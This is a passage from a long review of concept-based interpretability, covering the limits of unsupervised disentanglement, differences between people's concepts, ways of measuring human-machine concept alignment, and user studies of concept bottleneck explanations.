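Learning the right concepts from pictures is even harder without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method is guaranteed to find a disentangled representation this way for arbitrary data.

Suppose redness and gloss vary independently across pictures of cars, and each follows the same bell curve around zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and follow the same bell curve. Someone could generate the pictures by sampling redness and gloss directly, or by sampling the scaled sum and difference and calculating redness and gloss from them. Both procedures produce the same distribution of pictures. A network that has found redness and gloss is disentangled if the first procedure was used, but if the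 second was used, each of its variables mixes two factors. No one can tell from the pictures alone which procedure was used.

The theorem covers any two or more independent, continuously varying factors, whether or not they follow bell curves. One can convert each factor to a bell-curve scale, mix them there, and convert the results back.

Real pictures may have structure that rules out most of these alternatives. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't account for such structure. Natural latents, discussed earlier, are one attempt to describe it, but a method that relies on structure has to assume the right kind.

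Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods in practice. They trained each one on seven collections of pictures, with six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting, for a total of 12,600 networks. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random start.

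Without labels, good runs were of little use because nobody could identify them. The settings that had worked best on one collection and measure rarely helped with another. On a randomly chosen collection and measure, those settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model only 54.9 per cent of the time. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers over 14,000 networks and eight collections and reaches the same conclusion.

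### What extra information can recover

Later theorems avoid the impossibility result by assuming more about the data. They establish identifiability, which means any two models that fit the data equally well must have the same concepts, apart from specified harmless differences, such as the order of the concepts.

An intervention can help distinguish the cars' true factors from the sum and difference of those factors. Suppose someone repaints the cars so that redness varies twice as widely, while gloss stays as it was. Redness and gloss are still independent, but their sum and difference both vary more widely, and the correlation between the sum and the difference has risen from 0 to 0.6. If we know that each intervention changes only one factor, the sum and the difference can't be the true factors.

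Fokkema and colleagues describe many methods that use interventions, videos, or pairs of pictures showing what would have happened if something had been different. Bortolotti and colleagues mention work by Rajendran and colleagues that uses data from several environments and needs no labels for the answers. The table compares these approaches.

| Information | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
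|---|---|---|
| pictures alone (Locatello and colleagues) | independent factors | no guarantee |
| final answers (Bortolotti and colleagues) | the four conditions above, including no definite shortcuts | the concepts, up to order and one-to-one changes of value, and a matching rule |
| interventions, altered pairs or video | a reversible process turns the factors into pictures, plus conditions specific to each method | the factors, up to order and a separate transformation of each, or sometimes only groups of factors |
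| several environments | the concepts are linear features of the model's representation | those concepts, which may be discrete |
| a few concept labels (Fokkema and colleagues) | another method has already separated the factors, and these match the human concepts one to one | each concept's name and how to translate its values |

Interventions or video can separate the factors without naming them, and a few labels can then supply the names. But if the first step merges two factors, adding those labels afterward won't separate them.

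### Factors that are not the reader's concepts

These theorems guarantee at most that a model finds the factors or concepts assumed to lie behind the data. A reader's concepts may be different, as in the examples of the colour-blind observer and the ripe apple. Fokkema and colleagues relax their one-to-one assumption to allow concepts that depend on a group of factors, but each group can belong to only one concept.

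Suppose a tomato's look depends on its colour and how wrinkled it is. A cook uses colour to decide whether the tomato is red, and both colour and wrinkles to decide whether it is ripe. Even if a method recovered both factors perfectly, matching each factor to one of the cook's concepts would not capture "ripe", because ripeness depends on both. A network could learn "ripe" as a combination of the two from labelled tomatoes, but it would then need the labels to learn the concept's meaning as well as its name.

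Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit, since it requires the model's concepts to have the same possible values as the true ones. Marconato and colleagues say the case where the two sets of concepts differ is unexplored, and they expect it to produce more shortcuts.

The true concepts in these tasks are usually those that appear in the rule, so they reflect the vocabulary of whoever wrote it. If the driving rule mentions only "obstacles", a network could satisfy every condition of the theorem with one variable that responds equally to a child and a cardboard box. Its concept would be exactly what the rule's writer intended, but a passenger who asked why the car had stopped couldn't find out whether there was a child in the road.

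## Whose concepts count, and how agreement is measured

The word "obstacle" in a driving rule means whatever the rule's writer meant by it, and a label such as "red" means whatever the labellers meant. This matters mainly if people mean different things by common words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested whether they do.

### How far people differ over common words

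They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about ten animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and judged which of two other animals was more similar to it, such as a whale or a penguin. Everyone saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't guessing.

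Marti and colleagues then grouped the people who shared a target by the similarity of their answers. Their method doesn't fix the number of groups beforehand. Before the answers are taken into account, the tenth person has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a new group and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. This favours a small number of groups unless the answers clearly support more. The method also assumes that two members of a group agree about as often as one person gives the same answer when asked twice, so ordinary inconsistency shouldn't produce extra groups.

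The study found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many variants they had missed, the researchers used a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If many groups have only one member, there are probably others that nobody in the sample belongs to. For example, if four of ten groups have one member and two have two members, the basic formula adds about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 14. Using a refined version, the researchers estimated totals between 5 and 50. The lower end of these ranges doesn't fit the claim in the paper's summary that even common nouns have "at least ten to thirty" variants.

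The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14 and 70 per cent for the animals and between 13 and 33 per cent for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, gave similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that people could be disagreeing about "graceful" and not about seals.

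People were largely unaware of these differences. For each answer they gave in the first experiment, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses stayed around two-thirds whether the true figure was near 0 or near 80, and rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave.

The paper probably overstates how much people disagree. It reports an average agreement between people of 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent, and concludes that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But on a question with two possible answers, two people agree half the time even when opinion is evenly split, and more often when there is a majority. An average of 33 per cent is therefore impossible unless the figures measure something other than raw agreement. If they are corrected for chance, 50 per cent would mean that two people gave the same answer about three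 times in four.

The questions also concerned how one animal compares with others. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same finches in a set of photographs. Concept labels record only what people pick out, so the groups don't show that people would label pictures differently. Marti and colleagues describe an older experiment that is better evidence of such differences. In it, the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagree mostly about unusual shapes.

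Unusual shapes might simply leave everyone unsure. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate such borderline cases from real differences in concepts. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces one feature at a time, each passing the face to the next person. Different groups tried to make the face as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions.

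When Liu and colleagues combined the ratings into positive and negative feeling, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But ratings of how well "happy" described a face varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. The researchers had adjusted for differences in how people use a rating scale, so people differ even over clear examples. The ratings measured degree, though, and someone who finds a face slightly happy may give it the same yes-or-no label as someone who finds it very happy.

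Other evidence suggests more agreement among people. According to *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on work by Hebart and colleagues, people share a mental representation of objects that depends on a few meaningful dimensions. People could share these dimensions but weight them differently, which would be compatible with the groups that Marti and colleagues found. For example, two people could disagree about whether a penguin is more like a seal or a chicken because one gives more weight to habitat and the other to biological kind.

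### Labels that match nobody

When people mean different things by a word, pooling their labels can produce a concept that none of them has. Suppose three people label cars as "sporty". Ann calls a car sporty if it is low, Ben if it has two doors, and Carla if its paint is bright. They label eight cars, one for each combination of these features, and the training set keeps the majority label for each car.

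Ann disagrees with the majority about two cars. She thinks a low car with four doors and dull paint is sporty, and that a tall car with two doors and bright paint isn't. Ben and Carla also each disagree with the majority about two cars. A model that reproduced the majority labels perfectly would have a concept accuracy of 100 per cent, but Ann, Ben and Carla, who supplied the labels, would each think it was wrong about a quarter of the cars. Marti and colleagues mention a similar warning from Tucker and Messick in 1963 that the "average person" in a study may not resemble any of the participants.

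*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* warns that labels from existing collections may have familiar names but meanings that conflict with the user's. To a doctor, for example, an "acute" illness is one that came on suddenly, while a patient may think it means severe. If the training set pools labels from doctors and patients, the model's variable for "acute" will partly track both meanings. If the labels come only from doctors, a patient who thinks the word means severe will misread the explanation without noticing. An unfamiliar word like "intraepithelial" is safer in this respect, because the patient knows that they don't understand it.

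*Avoiding Conflict* links differences in what people know about words to differences in expertise, so we should expect those differences to be largest in specialised fields. Sometimes an authority decides which meaning applies. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. A model's builders can make a similar choice, but they need to tell readers whose meaning they chose.

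People can also settle differences by talking. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems should adapt their concepts during a conversation, as people do. This would let one model serve both the doctor and the patient, but someone would still have to check that it had adapted correctly.

### Testing variables one at a time

Once the builders have chosen a person, they can measure how well a model's variables match that person's concepts. The definition based on name transfer requires that a variable doesn't mix concepts and that it rises or falls steadily with its own concept. Marconato and colleagues discuss three ways to test both conditions.

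Linear DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) tests both conditions at once. Researchers collect pictures with known concept values, rescale all values to between 0 and 1, and fit a weighted sum of the machine's variables to predict each concept. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The score is highest when the predictions are accurate and each machine variable helps to predict only one concept.

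The interventional robustness score tests only for mixing. Researchers hold one factor fixed, force the others to new values, and measure how far the machine variable moves. To test whether the variable keeps its values in order, they can set one factor to several values while holding the others fixed. They then record the distance between each pair of factor values and between the corresponding machine values. A rank correlation shows whether larger distances in the factor go with larger distances in the machine variable.

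The table shows the results of simple versions of these tests on four invented variables. Redness and gloss vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The rank correlation uses redness values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Machine variable | Variation in redness that a linear rule explains | Largest shift when gloss is forced | Rank correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × redness + 2 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
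| redness + gloss | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| \|redness − 0.5\| | 0% | 0 | −0.23 |
| redness²⁰ | 25% | 0 | 0.71 |

The robustness test detects the sum but not the folded variable, and the rank correlation does the reverse. The linear rule detects both, but it also gives a low score to the twentieth power of redness, even though it meets both conditions. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a high linear DCI implies alignment, but that an aligned variable can score low if its scale is curved. They therefore recommend testing for mixing and order separately.

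Their test for order has a milder version of the same fault. It compares distances between values, and the twentieth power changes those distances a lot. A small increase in redness, from 0.75 to 1, raises the machine variable from about 0.003 to 1. A rank correlation between the values themselves would be exactly 1, because the order is unchanged. The test's lower score is still a useful warning if readers will see the variable's values without having learned its scale.

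A high linear DCI also implies alignment only if the concepts vary separately in the data. In the collection of red sports cars and blue family cars, color and type of car always change together. The other two tests avoid this problem by changing one factor at a time, but they require pictures that differ in only one factor.

According to Marconato and colleagues, none of the three measures suits concepts that cause one another or that only make sense in groups. The test for order would require heating a metal bar while keeping it from glowing, and a machine that stores position as a distance and an angle would fail the robustness test. Marconato and colleagues leave better measures for these cases to future work.

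### Comparing patterns of similarity

Another approach compares how a person and a machine relate many things to one another, without matching individual variables. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and traces the question of whether two people experience colours the same way back to John Locke.

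The best-known method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show both systems the same items, record how each responds, and calculate the distance between each system's responses to every pair of items. They then correlate the two tables of distances. This method works even when the responses themselves can't be compared directly. One study used it to compare people with monkeys, using brain scans for the people and electrodes for the monkeys.

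The choice of correlation can affect how much agreement researchers find. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes rank correlation as attractive because stretching the distances doesn't change it, as long as their order stays the same. But this means it treats distances of 1, 2 and 3 as identical to distances of 1, 2 and 100. Some researchers first fit a transformation from one system to the other. A flexible enough transformation can match almost anything, as with translations between a network and an algorithm, so the paper calls for testing it on items not used to fit it.

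Even a perfect score may not show which name belongs to which concept. Suppose red, green and blue are equally far apart for both a person and a machine. There are six ways to pair the machine's three concepts with the person's, and all six preserve every distance. The machine could use "red" for green, "green" for blue and "blue" for red, and its distances would still match the person's exactly.

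Adding orange leaves only two pairings that preserve the distances, as long as both observers place it close to red and equally far from green and blue. One is the correct pairing, and the other swaps green and blue. Adding a shade close to blue but far from green rules out the swap. So similarities can identify which names correspond if the pattern is irregular enough.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues used this idea to compare people with language models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different 93 colours look from one another. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as the code that web pages use for it. They also calculated the distances between the colours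 in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB.

They then removed the names and used an algorithm to search for the pairing of colours that best preserved the distances. The table compares each set of distances with the average ratings of people with typical colour vision. Random pairing would match about 1 per cent of the colours correctly.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
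|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 correlates with people only slightly better than LAB does, but the algorithm matched 85 of the 93 colours for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. So a fairly high correlation can hide large differences in detail. The matching rate may exaggerate these differences, though, because it counts a colour as wrong even when the algorithm pairs it with a very similar shade, as often happened with GPT-3.5.

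Both GPT models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. When Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4 with colour-blind people, the correlation was 0.67, but the algorithm matched only one of the 93 colours correctly. The same model could therefore be well aligned with most readers but poorly aligned with a substantial minority. Each group's ratings were also averages, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that GPT-4 agreed with any particular person.

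Rane and colleagues argue that similar patterns of distance offer clues but no guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. Their example is a classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background of photographs. If its training pictures had always shown wolves in snow and other animals elsewhere, its distances between those pictures could have looked sensible.

### Comparing a model's mistakes with a human hierarchy

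People also organise concepts into hierarchies, in which an oak is a tree and a tree is a plant. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty follows such a hierarchy. The test assumes that a model confuses concepts it treats as similar.

Suppose an image classifier gives probabilities of 0.6 to "oak", 0.2 to "maple" and 0.2 to "willow". Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is about 1.37 bits. The probabilities for all trees add up to 1, so the uncertainty one level up is 0. All of the uncertainty is about which kind of tree the image shows. If the classifier had divided the same probabilities between an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, moving up a level would leave all 1.37 bits, because the three belong to different groups. The average drop in entropy from moving up a level is called the abstraction match.

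Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small, older image classifier that correctly identified 67.7 per cent of its test pictures. The pictures belonged to 100 classes, which the dataset's designers arranged in 20 groups of five. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier was confident about a single class or a single group, but these decisions accounted for only 18 per cent of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, its confidence was spread across at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its mistakes were therefore more than confusions between similar things.

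Merging babies, boys, girls, men and women into "people" removed 74 per cent of the classifier's uncertainty about those pictures, but merging classes into groups such as "medium mammals" removed hardly any. For one picture, the classifier was divided between a shark, a whale and a dolphin. This counts as a serious confusion in the dataset's hierarchy, which puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. But most people would find it understandable, because the three look alike in a small picture.

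A low score can reflect a poor choice of hierarchy. The dataset has two groups of vehicles only because each group had to contain exactly five classes, and no model should be expected to learn the difference. A zoologist and a child would sort animals differently, so the score also depends on whose hierarchy the researchers use. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their hierarchy represents collective knowledge and that individual doctors, for example, may organise medical concepts differently.

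The method also depends on the model being unsure. A classifier that is always confident and correct makes no confusions to compare with the hierarchy, so the method can't show whether it recognises wolves by the animal or by the snow around it.

The size of the human vocabulary also affects the results. An existing test checks whether language models prefer a specific answer to a general one, such as Alberta rather than Canada for the location of a ski resort. BERT-large, a model from 2018, preferred the listed specific answer for 42 per cent of locations. When Boggust and colleagues accepted every related word at each level of a large dictionary-like hierarchy, the figure rose to 97 per cent.

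They also compared correct answers at any level with all the incorrect ones. Across the five models and three tasks, a correct answer had the highest probability at most 27 per cent of the time. This result may be less bad than it sounds, because the incorrect words far outnumbered the correct ones and the measure compares only the most probable word from each set.

In another case, the labels differed from the official concepts. Hospitals use codes from the International Classification of Diseases to record each patient's conditions, and researchers train models to assign these codes to doctors' notes. Boggust and colleagues asked four coding experts to compare the labels in a widely used collection of hospital records with the official hierarchy of over 21,000 codes.

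The experts were concerned to find many codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, such as unspecified anaemia. Good coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details so they can record the exact condition. A model could match the labels in the records perfectly and still use "unspecified anaemia" for patients whose type of anaemia the doctor knew. It would then agree with the people who labelled the records but not with the experts or the official standard.

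## Whether shared meaning is necessary or sufficient for understanding

A patient who learns that a model recorded the code "unspecified anaemia" may know what the words mean, be able to predict what the model will record for the next patient, or know why the model recorded that code. People call all three understanding, and a patient can have one without the others.

In the sports car example, the explanation gives "red" as the main reason the classifier's output was "positive". A reader understands the words if they know what the variable called "red" responds to. They can predict the classifier's behavior if they can work out its output for a car they haven't seen. They know why the output was "positive" if they know which property of this car made the difference, and how.

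Understanding the words requires shared meaning almost by definition, but predicting the classifier's answers doesn't. Someone who has watched it sort 500 cars may guess the next answer correctly without knowing any of its concepts. A misunderstanding can also be harmless. If all glossy cars were red and all red cars glossy, a reader who thought that a variable for gloss meant "red" would never make a wrong prediction because of the mistake.

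Shared meaning isn't enough to ensure that a person understands even the words of an explanation. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* concedes that a person may misread an explanation made of aligned concepts because of inattention, confusion or information overload. A birdwatcher who knows all 112 attributes in the bird collection can still overlook the important one when given the full list. Marconato and colleagues consider the presentation about as important as the content, but they leave the design of interfaces to others. They claim only that a lack of alignment can severely hamper communication. Even for an attentive reader, an explanation in familiar concepts can misdescribe the model or describe something too complicated to follow.

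### Shared words in an unfaithful explanation

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* distinguishes alignment, the relation between an explainer's concepts and the person's, from faithfulness, the relation between those concepts and the model's internal variables. Either can hold without the other.

Suppose a classifier labels a car "positive" whenever the car is glossy, and colour has no effect on its output. It has just labelled a glossy red sports car "positive". Four explainers each attribute that label to one concept.

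| Name in the explanation | What the explainer's variable responds to | Aligned? | Faithful? | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "glossy" | gloss | yes | yes | nothing |
| "red" | redness | yes | no | finding the concept the classifier uses |
| "red" | gloss | no | yes | a new name |
| "red" | sporty shape | no | no | a new concept and its correct name |

Anyone who believes the car was accepted for being red will wrongly expect the classifier to reject a glossy blue car. All three faulty explanations lead to this mistake, but different tests reveal its source. Comparing the explainer's "red" variable with pictures of matt red and glossy blue cars shows whether it responds to gloss instead of redness. If the variable does respond to redness, this comparison can't show that the explanation is unfaithful. Someone has to repaint the car and see that the classifier's answer stays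 the same.

An explanation with two faults can also lead a reader to a true conclusion. Suppose a classifier accepts glossy cars, whether or not they are red, and an explainer uses a variable that responds to redness but is named "glossy". A reader will correctly conclude that the classifier accepts glossy cars, even though the variable has the wrong name and doesn't affect the classifier's answer. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is aligned or faithful.

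A bottleneck model without a side channel computes its answer from its concept variables, so the main risk is that the variables are misnamed. For explainers, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* recommends an invertible map between the model's variables and the extracted concepts, so that no information is lost in either direction. This makes a faithful explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one. An explainer that extracts both redness and gloss perfectly may still give all the weight to "red" if it estimates their importance from a collection in which every glossy car is red.

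### Shared concepts in a rule nobody can follow

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, describe an engineer who uses a model to predict equipment failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks about thermal stress, the accumulated exposure to high temperatures, and degradation, the wear that this stress causes. Suppose the model has accurate variables for temperature, thermal stress and degradation, but relates them through a dense neural network. The engineer can read every value and understand what it represents, but can't tell how the values influenced one another, and so doesn't know why the model expects a failure.

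A simple linear rule may be easy to follow even if its variables correspond to nothing the engineer recognises. A person who shares the model's variables for temperature and colour can still be misled if they believe that one causes the other but the model includes no such causal link.

De Felice and colleagues propose that users specify which relations between concepts they would accept. An engineer might require that more thermal stress never leads to less degradation. The model's mechanism counts as aligned if it is one of the relations the user accepts.

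Requiring that each concept only push the answer towards "yes" can exclude absurd rules and still permit incomprehensible ones. Six yes-or-no concepts have 64 combinations, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. The requirement leaves 7,828,354 of them. An engineer could approve of all of these in principle and still be unable to follow the one the model uses. Limiting the model to short rules or weighted sums would help more, but might reduce accuracy if the task needs something more complicated.

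### How much agreement is enough

Marconato and colleagues don't think that understanding requires perfect alignment. One way they relax this requirement is by accepting approximate agreement, since slight differences in meaning are unlikely to affect communication much. People often manage to communicate despite the differences that Marti and colleagues found. How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the application.

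How much agreement is enough also depends on the individual case. In the original sports car explanation, "red" had a weight of 3, the total was 2.25, and any total above zero gave "positive". If the reader's estimate of redness differs from the model's value by *δ*, the reader's total differs by 3*δ*, so the reader will predict the right answer as long as *δ* is below 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. For a car with a total of 0.15, the limit is only 0.05. "Car" had a weight of 0.5, so for that second car the reader's estimate of "car" could be off by almost 0.3. A reader can't tell from an average alignment score whether the agreement is good enough for a particular case.

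Small errors can also build up when a model's forecast depends on its own earlier forecasts. De Felice and colleagues warn that alignment could decay exponentially unless the model preserves the meaning of its concepts at each step. Suppose a value for thermal stress has a 95 per cent chance of staying correct each hour, and later steps never repair an error. After 20 hours, the chance that it is still correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

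The other relaxation requires shared meaning only for the concepts that the explanations might use. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives the example of a model that classifies apples as ripe or unripe. The model's explanations may mention "red" but never "blue", so the person and the model don't need to mean the same thing by "blue".

This is reasonable for a reader who wants to understand one explanation, but riskier for one who wants to predict the model's behavior, because prediction involves new cases. For example, someone who learns that the model classified an apple as ripe because it is red may want to know what the model would do with a green one.

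Readers also learn from what an explanation leaves out. If it doesn't mention bruises, they may assume that the apple has none. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose explanations give almost no basis for such an assumption. It sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate ones using six concepts, including whether the email asks the recipient to open an attachment. The model classified about 92 per cent of 1,000 test emails correctly but detected the attachment concept in only 7 per cent of the 67 emails labelled with it, so a user would see "not detected" for about 62 of them. A user who took "not detected" to mean that an email made no such request would still usually be right, but only because the request is rare. About 6.2 per cent of the emails marked "not detected" had the label, compared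 with 6.7 per cent of all the emails. Language models had supplied the labels, so some of the misses may be labelling errors.

So a concept can safely remain unaligned only if readers won't draw conclusions from its absence either.

### Translating a concept or learning a new one

A known translation can make up for a misleading name. A reader who knows that the variable called "red" measures gloss can take "red: 0.9" to mean that the car is very glossy. De Felice and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which uses a translation function to connect the model's values to the person's when the two take different forms. The function can also turn a detailed value into a coarser concept, such as a temperature of 140 degrees into "overheating".

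The reader still needs concepts to translate into. "Red means gloss" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what gloss is. Sometimes a reader can combine concepts, for example by using both redness and gloss to understand a variable that is their sum.

If no manageable translation exists, the reader may be able to learn the concept, as the grandmasters may have done with some of AlphaZero's. The reader and the machine then both have the concept. People can therefore reach a shared meaning through learning or translation, without starting with the machine's concepts or using the same names for them.

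De Felice and colleagues consider aligned concepts and mechanisms necessary for interpretability in models of time series. For concepts, a weaker claim is easier to defend. To know why a model answered as it did, a reader must eventually be able to tell, at least roughly and for the cases that matter, what would have changed the variable responsible for the answer. They may use one of their own concepts, a combination of several, or one they have just learned. A reader can predict the answer without being able to do this.

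The weaker claim is arguably true by definition, because knowing which property made a difference includes being able to recognise that property. But it still excludes something that people might mistake for an explanation. An engineer could trace an answer to unit 312 of a network, switch the unit off and see the answer change. They would then know which part of the network was responsible, but not which property of the car mattered. De Felice and colleagues make a similar distinction between understanding a model's computations and understanding what its variables mean.

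### Do people notice a wrong concept?

Experiments can test whether people benefit from sharing concepts with a model. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) cites several earlier studies, including one by Colin and colleagues from 2022, in which concept explanations helped people detect that a model relied on irrelevant features. Most of these explanations showed a single feature that was easy to isolate, such as a watermark on an x-ray.

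*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested more complicated concepts with 33 people, who judged a simulated AI system that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each explanation was a set of five picture fragments that supposedly showed what the system had seen. For a man walking on the tracks, a precise set showed other people walking on tracks. A more general set showed people doing various things on tracks, and a set with the wrong action showed only people standing on tracks.

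Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100. The average was 62.8 for precise concepts, 54.8 for more general ones and 56.6 for those that got the action wrong. So people didn't distinguish a useful generalisation from a systematic mistake about what the person was doing. They were much more sensitive to mistakes about people's position relative to the tracks, for which the average rating was 39.9.

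They also wrote a name for each concept. When all five fragments showed the wrong action, only 35 per cent of the names mentioned any action. Someone who read the other names, such as "person on tracks", couldn't have discovered the mistake. This is a problem for methods in which people name a machine's concepts by looking at examples, because a name may include only what the person considered important.

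Müller and Klausing followed this up with a study of 59 people, using concepts that sometimes included the background of the scene, which was irrelevant to the danger. Example pictures that all had the same background as the original suggested that the system had relied on the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the system wouldn't work well on other pictures.

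| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The small difference for background was not statistically significant, and it went in the wrong direction. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same one and 40 had no clear preference. The participants knew what a background is, but they apparently either didn't infer from the repetition that the system relied on it or didn't regard this as a fault. Ratings of performance are an indirect measure. A direct test would have asked participants whether the system would give the same answer in a different place.

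People can also find an explanation helpful without being helped by it. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studied this with 32 people who looked at pictures of products and a model's verdict on whether each was defective. It counts an explanation as misleading if a person finds it helpful but judges the verdict wrongly. Of the methods compared, the concept-based one had the lowest rate of misleading explanations, at 3.1 per cent. The measure doesn't show that the explanation caused the wrong judgement, since the person might have made the same mistake without it.

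### Predicting a model and catching its errors

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) designed a test in which participants had to recognise concepts in a picture and use them to guess the model's answer. The explanations contained 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and another version replaced the concepts with ten pictures that the model put in the same class. This comparison is useful because pictures might let people predict the model without sharing any named concept with it. Bogani and colleagues take this work as a sign that users may find models with many concepts impractical, so they used only six, but they didn't test how the number of concepts affects users.

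Their own study is much larger than most and measures whether explanations improve people's decisions. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. In the other, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow was in a photograph. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Some people had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw which of the six concepts it had detected, and others could change those concepts and see whether the answer changed.

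The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The first three figures in the last column are estimates from the paper's rounded averages, so they could be off by a few points.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| model's answer | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| answer and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
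| answer and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than those who saw only the model's answer. The comparison with unaided people is less reliable in the sparrow experiment, because around 60 per cent of the people assigned to the unaided group failed an attention check and were excluded.

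In the email task, the concepts helped people catch the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer. In the sparrow task, the concepts seem to have helped mainly by making people more willing to accept correct answers. When the model was wrong about a sparrow, people working unaided did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

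In the sparrow experiment, about a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Bogani and colleagues excluded them and found that the rest were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. They attribute the improvement mainly to people resisting the model's errors better, because accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent when the model was wrong and only from 89 to 91 per cent when it was right. But the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the gain on its errors added about 1 point to overall accuracy and the gain on its correct answers added about 1.6. People who bother to change concepts may also be more careful.

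Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept explanations are more likely to help when the concepts are objective and easy to identify. Two of them labelled the test items using the same definitions as the participants, and at first agreed on 90 per cent of the concepts for sparrows but only 74 per cent for emails. Yet fixed concepts helped people catch errors only in the email task. The tasks also differed in how familiar they were, and people who know what a fraudulent email looks like may find it easier to overrule a model. The two experiments therefore can't show how much the clarity of the concepts matters by itself.

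Furby and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied how people use the ability to change a model's concepts. Their participants were dermatology experts and, in a separate blackjack experiment, members of the public. The experts corrected mistakes about as often as they adjusted concepts for other reasons. They changed fewer concepts as time went on, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that they had learned how the model behaved, though they might also have lost interest. In the blackjack experiment, which had only 13 people in each group, participants made more changes when the model was inaccurate.

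### The missing experiment on concept names

None of these studies varied the accuracy of concept names while keeping everything else the same. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate concept accuracy systematically, but they looked for its effects in the sparrow experiment. They considered only photographs the model had classified correctly and counted how many of the six concepts it had got wrong, which was never more than two.

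Among people who couldn't change the concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.72. One error would lower a 90 per cent chance of being right to about 87 per cent. Among people who could change the concepts, errors didn't reduce accuracy. The difference between the groups was just significant (*p* = 0.042), but the effect of errors was not significant in either group separately. The result is therefore only weak evidence that visible mistakes make people distrust a correct answer.

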